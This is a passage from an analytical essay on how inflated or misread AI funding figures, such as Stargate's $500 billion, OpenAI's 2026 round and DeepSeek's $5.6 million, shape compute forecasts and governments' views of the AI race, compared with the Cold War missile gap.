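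*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027, used announced sums more directly. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the computing power behind the scenario, starting with how many AI chips the world could make, which depended mostly on the supply of high-speed memory and advanced chip packaging. Dean used announced budgets only to divide the chips among companies. For example, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025, and Dean assumed that 70% would go to servers. Dean counted xAI's announced $30 billion in full because it was for servers alone.

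The result can be checked against Epoch AI's later estimates. The table gives computing power at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same performance. The forecast for each company adds the purchases Dean expected in 2025 to what Dean thought the company already had.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
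| Google | About 4.0 million | 4 to 5 million |
| Meta | About 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | About 1.5 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

Dean's forecast was close for the world total, Google and Meta, but it gave xAI more than twice as much computing power as it had. Some of xAI's chips may have arrived late or cost more than Dean assumed, and Epoch AI calls its own numbers tentative. But the large error was for the only private company in the table, which published no regular accounts to check its announcement against. Because chip supply fixed the world total, the error gave xAI too large a share without adding any chips to that total. An inflated figure can more easily mislead forecasts of who is ahead than forecasts of how fast the whole field is moving.

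The forecaster Peter Wildeford came closer to being misled by a funding headline. When Nvidia and OpenAI announced their letter of intent in September 2025, Wildeford expected the 10-gigawatt cluster to be running around 2027 or 2028, then withdrew the prediction, as Mowshowitz recorded. Wildeford had also pointed out that nobody knew how many years the $100 billion would be spread over. The plan later fell through. But OpenAI has since forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts from all its suppliers in 2027, so the withdrawn prediction might still turn out roughly right about OpenAI's total capacity.

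### Checking announcements against buildings

A data center is hard to hide, and Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest ones, based on satellite images, building permits and other open sources. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) uses satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia.

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. One part of the Horinger site had nearly the same buildings as the rest but far fewer cooling towers, and Cottier and Bye left it out because it probably held no powerful AI chips. The other four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment, and three of them seemed to be in use. In one image, colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans showed they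 were turning.

Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C has about 76% of the performance of an H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate for Horinger and about eight times that of the top of the range.

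Power is a poor measure of computing capacity when data centers use different chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of running equipment at the site, with fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's data centers averaged about 900 per megawatt at the end of 2025. A Chinese announcement of 1 gigawatt may therefore represent about half as much computing capacity as an American announcement of the same size.

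Checking can also support a figure that sounds inflated. In August 2026, Musk said that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, and possibly more than 10. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, SemiAnalysis analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen, Nanos and colleagues (2026) concluded that the plan was real. They estimated that it would cost $300 billion to $500 billion, about as much as they expected Amazon's cloud business or Google to spend. They could be wrong, but a rival who halved every figure from Musk because of xAI's shortfall in 2025 might badly underestimate SpaceX.

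Satellite images don't show who is using a building. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX, but Anthropic now rents it, so anyone who counts chips by owner will credit the wrong lab. Nor do the images show whether a lab will be able to pay its rent in 2029. Coverage is also uneven. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differed by a factor of 15.

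### What changed the forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts during 2026 without relying on funding news. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to new models and the length of the tasks they could do. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs, and the labs' revenue, which comes from paying customers rather than investors.

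The biggest change came in November. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this their biggest source of evidence. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down.

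Their methods extend trends in AI's research ability, the share of research tasks it automates, and the speed-up that staff report. None uses the size of a funding round. Whitfill and colleagues' dates now look too late because their model doesn't allow for AI speeding up research in this way.

Funding still matters indirectly, since labs need money for chips. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of training compute to slow (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), and an inflated funding figure could lead a forecaster to expect that slowdown too late. But optimistic lab employees may now distort short-term forecasts more than funding headlines do. Lifland and colleagues warned that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

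### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Low cost figures can also mislead people about the race. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The following month it released R1, a model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. Many people mistook the $5.6 million for the whole cost of R1 and compared it with the billions that American labs were raising. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

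DeepSeek had written in the same paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and it was calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips. Buying the 2,048 chips used for V3 at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure. SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total.

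People dropped the qualification as the number spread, much as they dropped "up to" from Nvidia's $100 billion. They then compared the cost of one training run with everything a rival had raised. OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 was more than 1,000 times DeepSeek's figure. But Amodei wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the gap between single training runs was more like five- or tenfold.

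The cost figure had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell, so it was not enough on its own to cause the shock. In January people could try R1 for themselves, which probably did more to convince them that DeepSeek had caught up. The leading American companies did not conclude that they needed less money. Meta kept its plan, announced three days before the crash, to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year. Altman called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price," and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward in response. Low cost was part of what impressed him, but OpenAI's researchers could also download R1 and test it, so they did not have to rely on the cost figure alone.

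## Do governments misread the race because of funding headlines?

Governments repeat inflated AI funding figures and sometimes announce large figures of their own in response, but there is little evidence that these figures lead them to misjudge how advanced a rival's AI is. The clearest effect is on the competition for investment. In January 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI. Less than three weeks later, France's president presented a €109 billion plan as his country's equivalent.

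Unlike most readers of funding news, politicians can benefit from a large figure themselves. A president who announces an investment takes credit for the whole sum that day, while any shortfall appears years later.

Before a figure affects policy, it usually passes from a press event to news reports, then into a funding statistic, and then into a speech, a hearing or a strategy. Qualifiers such as "up to" can drop out at each stage, and a sum promised over several years can be reported as money raised in a single quarter.

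### How OpenAI's round entered the statistics

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced "$110B in new investment." Lazarus's *February was the biggest month in venture history* (2026) reported that Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, counted the full $110 billion in February. That helped make February a record month, with $189 billion of startup funding worldwide. OpenAI had apparently received none of the $110 billion by the end of the month. Without it, the total would have been $79 billion, still almost four times the $21.5 billion of February 2025.

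Other databases counted the larger sum of $122 billion in the first quarter. It makes up 46% of the $267.2 billion of US venture investment reported in the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting network, included it in a global total of $330.9 billion. KPMG also reports a US total of $267.2 billion, so the two reports almost certainly use the same data and don't independently confirm each other.

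AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* reports that Crunchbase put private AI funding for the quarter at $242 billion. OpenAI's $122 billion would be half of that. TechCrunch's *Startup funding shatters all records in Q1* (2026) also listed the full $122 billion among the deals behind that quarter's record.

By March 31, OpenAI had received about $27 billion from Amazon and the investors who joined that month, by SaaStr's count. SoftBank's first payment arrived a day later. Counting only that $27 billion for OpenAI would reduce the quarter's AI total from $242 billion to $147 billion. Nvidia's payments could add at most another $18.6 billion.

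The same practice makes later quarters look weaker, because the databases don't count the money again when it arrives. AIAIAI.FYI reports $102 billion of private AI funding in the third quarter, 58% less than in the first. If SoftBank's payments were counted when it made them and Nvidia's were excluded, the drop would be 24%, from $147 billion to $112 billion. An official who thought the first-quarter total was all cash already paid might have concluded in October that AI investment was collapsing.

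PitchBook credited the whole $122 billion to the first quarter to keep its method consistent, according to Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026). That is reasonable, since changing the method would make it hard to compare 2026 with earlier years. But it led to the claim that US startups had raised more in three months than in any full year except 2021 and 2025. If PitchBook had counted only the cash that had arrived, the quarter would also have fallen short of 2022 and 2024.

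#### Comparing countries

Promised money distorts comparisons between countries only slightly. AIAIAI.FYI adds private AI funding since the start of 2025 to the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Its totals are $1.65 trillion for the United States and $27.7 billion for China, a ratio of about 60 to 1. Removing OpenAI's entire 2026 round would lower the American figure by only 7%.

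The ratio is misleading mainly because, as AIAIAI.FYI explains, it excludes government programs and counts capital spending only for the four American companies. It therefore omits Chinese state funds and Alibaba's and Tencent's spending on data centers. The ratio also uses estimates of each country's share of private funding, based on another report's percentages. An American official who relied on the ratio would underestimate China, even if every dollar it counts had been paid.

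#### Do the publishers encourage a misreading?

The NVCA, which publishes the *Venture Monitor* with PitchBook, is the American venture industry's trade association and lobbies on taxes, AI rules and foreign investment. The report covers policy news a few pages from the record funding total, so it is an obvious way for a funding statistic to reach Congress.

However, the report stresses that investment would have been 73% lower without the five largest deals, and it doesn't use the total to argue that America is winning or losing a race. When US investment reached another record later in the year, the NVCA wrote that this "tells only part of the story." The industry wants officials to know that most startups find it hard to raise money, so it has its own reason to warn them about the headline figure.

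### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle stood beside him. Just Security quotes Trump as saying that a new American company would "invest $500 billion at least."

OpenAI's own announcement was more cautious, saying that the company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2025) gave the total as "up to $500 billion", with $100 billion expected at first. Trump therefore presented the sum as a minimum, OpenAI as an intention and the Associated Press as a maximum. In March, Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* called the figure "aspirational" and reported that the partners were still raising the first $100 billion.

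Trump also told the audience that the money "normally would have gone to China or other countries," according to NTD's *Trump Announces $500 Billion Investment to Build AI Infrastructure*. This was at least partly wrong, because construction at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in the second quarter of 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Axios judged that much of the AI investment the administration was celebrating would probably have happened whoever was in the White House.

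#### Doubts about the money

Elon Musk replied on X within a day that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman denied it. Musk was not a neutral judge, since he owned a rival lab and was suing OpenAI, but he was also advising Trump at the time. When reporters asked about this, Trump said the government was not putting up any of the money. A shortfall would cost the government nothing directly, so he could welcome the figure without checking it.

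The doubts looked justified at first. Six months after the announcement, the new company had no deal to build a data center and had reduced its near-term goal, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler concluded that Stargate existed "only in name." OpenAI had started using the name for separate agreements, including a large one with Oracle.

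These agreements turned Stargate into a real building program, though not quite the one Trump had described. Oracle owns or will own the computing hardware at most of the sites, and SoftBank at the others. Different developers put up the buildings, each with its own loans. There is no single fund that outsiders could check for $500 billion, or even $100 billion.

#### What the partners have built

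Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers the seven American sites as they stood in April 2026, 15 months after the announcement.

| Site | Running in April 2026 | Planned | Construction began | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | Early to mid-2024 | Mid-2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 2.0 GW | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 |
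| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 1.2 GW | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Unknown |

Only about 6% of the planned capacity was running, all of it at the site that predated the announcement. But crews were working at all seven sites, and Epoch AI concluded that the $500 billion project was now "more than pure ambition" and could still finish by 2029.

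Epoch AI expected the Milam County site to cost $32.5 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt of total power. By a rough calculation at that rate, the capacity running in April cost about $16 billion, and all seven sites would cost about $250 billion, half of the headline figure. The $16 billion excludes unfinished buildings, so the partners had spent more than that by April. Later sites may also use more expensive chips, which would raise the $250 billion total.

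OpenAI expanded its plans in August by leasing the Nvidia-backed campus in Pike County, Ohio. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the campus's capacity as 8 gigawatts, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives it as 10. At costs similar to Milam's, this campus and the original seven sites would together cost more than $500 billion. The January 2025 figure may therefore prove about right as a total for OpenAI's American data centers, but misleading about when the money would come and how certain it was.

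Progress since April has been slower than the totals suggest. In July, 18 months after the White House event, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of an American trade report, described serious risks to the project. Milam County still had no computing equipment running that month, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed the Doña Ana site as under construction in September. Oracle described Abilene as nearly complete in November. If Oracle's description is accurate, close to 1.2 gigawatts, an eighth of the original seven sites' capacity, was running or almost ready by late 2026.

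Some cancelled plans hardly matter to a government. OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have taken the Abilene data center to 2.1 gigawatts. According to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, it chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took on a 900-megawatt site next door. Anyone tracking OpenAI had to revise their forecast, but America's planned capacity did not shrink.

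### Europe's answers

Emmanuel Macron announced France's €109 billion of AI investment in a television interview on February 9, 2025, the day before an international AI summit opened in Paris. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate. France has about a fifth of America's population, and €109 billion was then a little over a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion, so the two plans were similar in size per person. The comparison also relied on Stargate's largest figure. Compared with the $100 billion that OpenAI had promised to start with, France's plan would have looked slightly bigger than America's.

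The French total consisted mainly of plans by companies and foreign investors, with very little new public money. The United Arab Emirates expected to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a data center campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield planned €20 billion. Together, these two plans made up roughly half of the total or more. Like the Stargate figure, the French figure combined projects spread over several years, some much firmer than others.

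The European Commission followed on February 11 with InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and that the EU would add €50 billion. The Commission's first contribution was to come from existing EU programs, so not all of the public money was new. Von der Leyen presented the plan as a reply to people who thought Europe had already lost the AI race to America and China, not as a response to Stargate in particular.

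Macron's comparison is the best evidence that an inflated figure in one country led to a large figure in another, but it is weaker evidence that Stargate changed what anyone built. Investors can't agree on a data center campus worth tens of billions of euros in 19 days, so most of the French projects must have been under discussion already. Stargate probably influenced how Macron added them up and described them. The comparison also doesn't show that he believed the $500 billion figure. He wanted to persuade investors that France was a serious place to build, and the largest American figure suited that purpose whether or not it was accurate.

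China's reaction is harder to judge. Within days of the Stargate announcement, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financial support for the AI industry over five years. The timing suggests a response to Stargate, but a bank needs more than a few days to prepare such a program, and the government had already been financing AI companies for years.

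### Zuckerberg's $600 billion

On September 4, 2025, Trump hosted a White House dinner for nearly three dozen technology executives and asked several of them how much they would invest in America. Tim Cook of Apple answered $600 billion, according to Storyboard18's *How much money?*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "I don't know, at least $600 billion" for spending up to 2028, according to Engadget.

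Later, as reporters were leaving the room, a live microphone caught Zuckerberg apologizing to President Trump (Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025)). He said he had not been ready and "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with" (Fortune, 2025).

Many people took this to mean that Zuckerberg had invented a figure to please Trump. But he said he had discussed two totals with the president, one up to 2028 and a higher one up to the end of the decade, and didn't know which Trump was asking about. In both accounts, Zuckerberg had more than one number available and wanted to give the one the president preferred.

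The $600 billion figure was not absurd. If it covers the four years from 2025 to 2028, it averages $150 billion a year. By AIAIAI.FYI's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made $496.7 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $166 billion each. Meta may spend less than the others, and some of its spending is abroad. But in November 2025, two months after the figure was first given with an "I don't know", Meta repeated it as a formal commitment that covered jobs as well as infrastructure.

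A government can learn little about AI by adding such pledges together. Cook also pledged $600 billion, but Apple's figure included payments to suppliers and other ordinary business in America, much of which had nothing to do with AI and would have happened anyway. A headline that credited the dinner with $1.2 trillion of AI investment would be wrong even if both companies spent everything they promised.

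The executives also had something to gain. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders’ Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025) reported that Trump told them in his opening remarks that the government was making it "very easy" to get electricity and permits for data centers. A company that hopes for quick permits has a reason to give a large number, and a president who wants credit for the investment has little reason to question it. An inflated figure can therefore persist without deceiving anyone in the room. Foreign governments, local officials and voters are more likely to take it literally because they have only the reports to go on.

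### Chinese state funds

American officials who worry about China's spending face a similar problem with its government guidance funds. Central and local governments set these up with private investors to finance industries the state considers important, including AI. Each fund registers a target size, and the targets add up to an enormous sum.

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted 1,741 funds by early 2020. They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). By the end of 2021, only 26% of the funds had reached their target size, and the shortfall was especially large inland.

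New technology companies received less help than even the amount raised suggests. Caixin Global (2020), a Chinese business news outlet, described the funds as a vast war chest "on paper." It reported that much of the capital had gone to mature companies that could easily raise money elsewhere. Funds crowded into the same fashionable investments, and many were badly managed.

In this case, a target entered the American policy debate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a "fact of the week" whose title said that Chinese government-backed funds aimed to control $1.7 trillion. The text below the title said the funds had raised $530 billion so far (ITIF, 2019), citing reports by China Money Network, a business news service. A congressional aide who read only the title would come away with a number more than three times the amount raised.

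ITIF considered $530 billion a serious threat in itself, so the correct figure might not have changed its advice. Comparing the guidance funds' target with American budgets can exaggerate the threat further, because the target is the total size of funds that invest over many years and in many industries besides AI. The $1.52 trillion target for 2021 is almost ten times the $157.8 billion that the US government spent on research and development in that year alone.

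Chinese state money still matters. CSET found that the funds were often inefficient but warned readers not to dismiss them casually, because they do bring money to new businesses and technologies. More recently, state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds for Chinese AI companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. American officials would be wrong to ignore the funds altogether because the old targets were inflated.

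### What the missile gap shows

The missile gap of the late 1950s is better documented than any case involving AI. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. This made Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass-producing missiles sound plausible. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could make such claims when the country had only a few missiles, and Khrushchev answered that the important thing was that the Americans believed them.

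Some Americans had reasons to believe it too. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and it estimated a larger Soviet force than the other services did. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on closing the gap. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but much of his evidence came from secret flights that had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not publish it.

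In September 1961, new satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained in a 1967 speech why the American buildup had continued anyway. The government knew how few missiles the Soviets had, but not how many they planned to build, so it prepared for the largest force they could produce. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, America would not have needed such a large arsenal.

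McNamara's explanation suggests that correcting an inflated AI figure might do less good than hoped. A government could learn that a rival had received only $30 billion of an announced $100 billion and still prepare for it to receive the rest. Governments have to plan for what a rival will build in three years, and satellite images of data centers reveal much less about that than about what it has already built.

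The comparison is weak in other ways too. Khrushchev exaggerated the number of weapons, but a funding headline exaggerates money, which might buy chips, which might train a dangerous model. A rival government could notice the error at each step. The Soviet Union was also secretive, while Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank have to disclose much of what they pay American labs. And Stargate's figure came from Washington, so it could frighten the Chinese or French governments but could hardly convince Americans that they were behind. Inflated Chinese targets are more like Khrushchev's boasts, because they could make American officials think they are behind.

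An imagined gap in AI would be harder to disprove than the missile gap was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Photographs can't show that a country's unreleased models are weaker than its rival fears, whereas in 1961 a few were enough to show that the missile gap didn't exist.

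### Money or capabilities?

Officials may mention funding mainly to illustrate beliefs they hold for other reasons. America began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and long before any lab announced a $100 billion round. In 2024, months before the Stargate announcement, a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The reasons for racing that Rendall and colleagues discuss are about power and don't depend on the size of any funding round: the first country to build such a system might dominate the others, and AI might threaten nuclear forces or help invent new weapons.

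Trump's reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 also fits this view. Six days after he announced $500 billion for Stargate, he called the Chinese lab's new model a "wake-up call" for American industry. If funding totals had determined what he thought of the race, a lab that appeared to have spent a few million dollars should not have worried him. Money still mattered, though, because part of what alarmed people was how little the lab had supposedly spent.

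Believing that America has a financial lead doesn't seem to have made its government more cautious either. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes fewer safety risks when its lead is larger. Trump has insisted that America is "leading China, and all others," yet his administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to win. Either it thinks the lead is fragile, or it opposes regulation for reasons mostly unrelated to the race. In both cases, more accurate funding figures probably wouldn't change its policy.

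Funding matters more when governments decide about electricity, land and permits, because they want the investment itself. A state that expects a $30 billion data center may approve a gas plant or grant tax breaks for it. If the developer then builds half as much, residents may have to pay for power lines nobody needs. So an inflated figure can distort policy even if officials understand AI well. But governments can protect themselves, for instance by making a company pay for its grid connection in advance or granting tax breaks only as the buildings go up.

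The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the greater danger with AI may be a mistake about what China wants. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that America risks provoking it to start. Large state funds are poor evidence that China is racing, because the money could be going to factory robots, chips and ordinary business software. An official who halves China's announced totals to allow for exaggeration still won't know whether any of the remaining money is meant for such a race.
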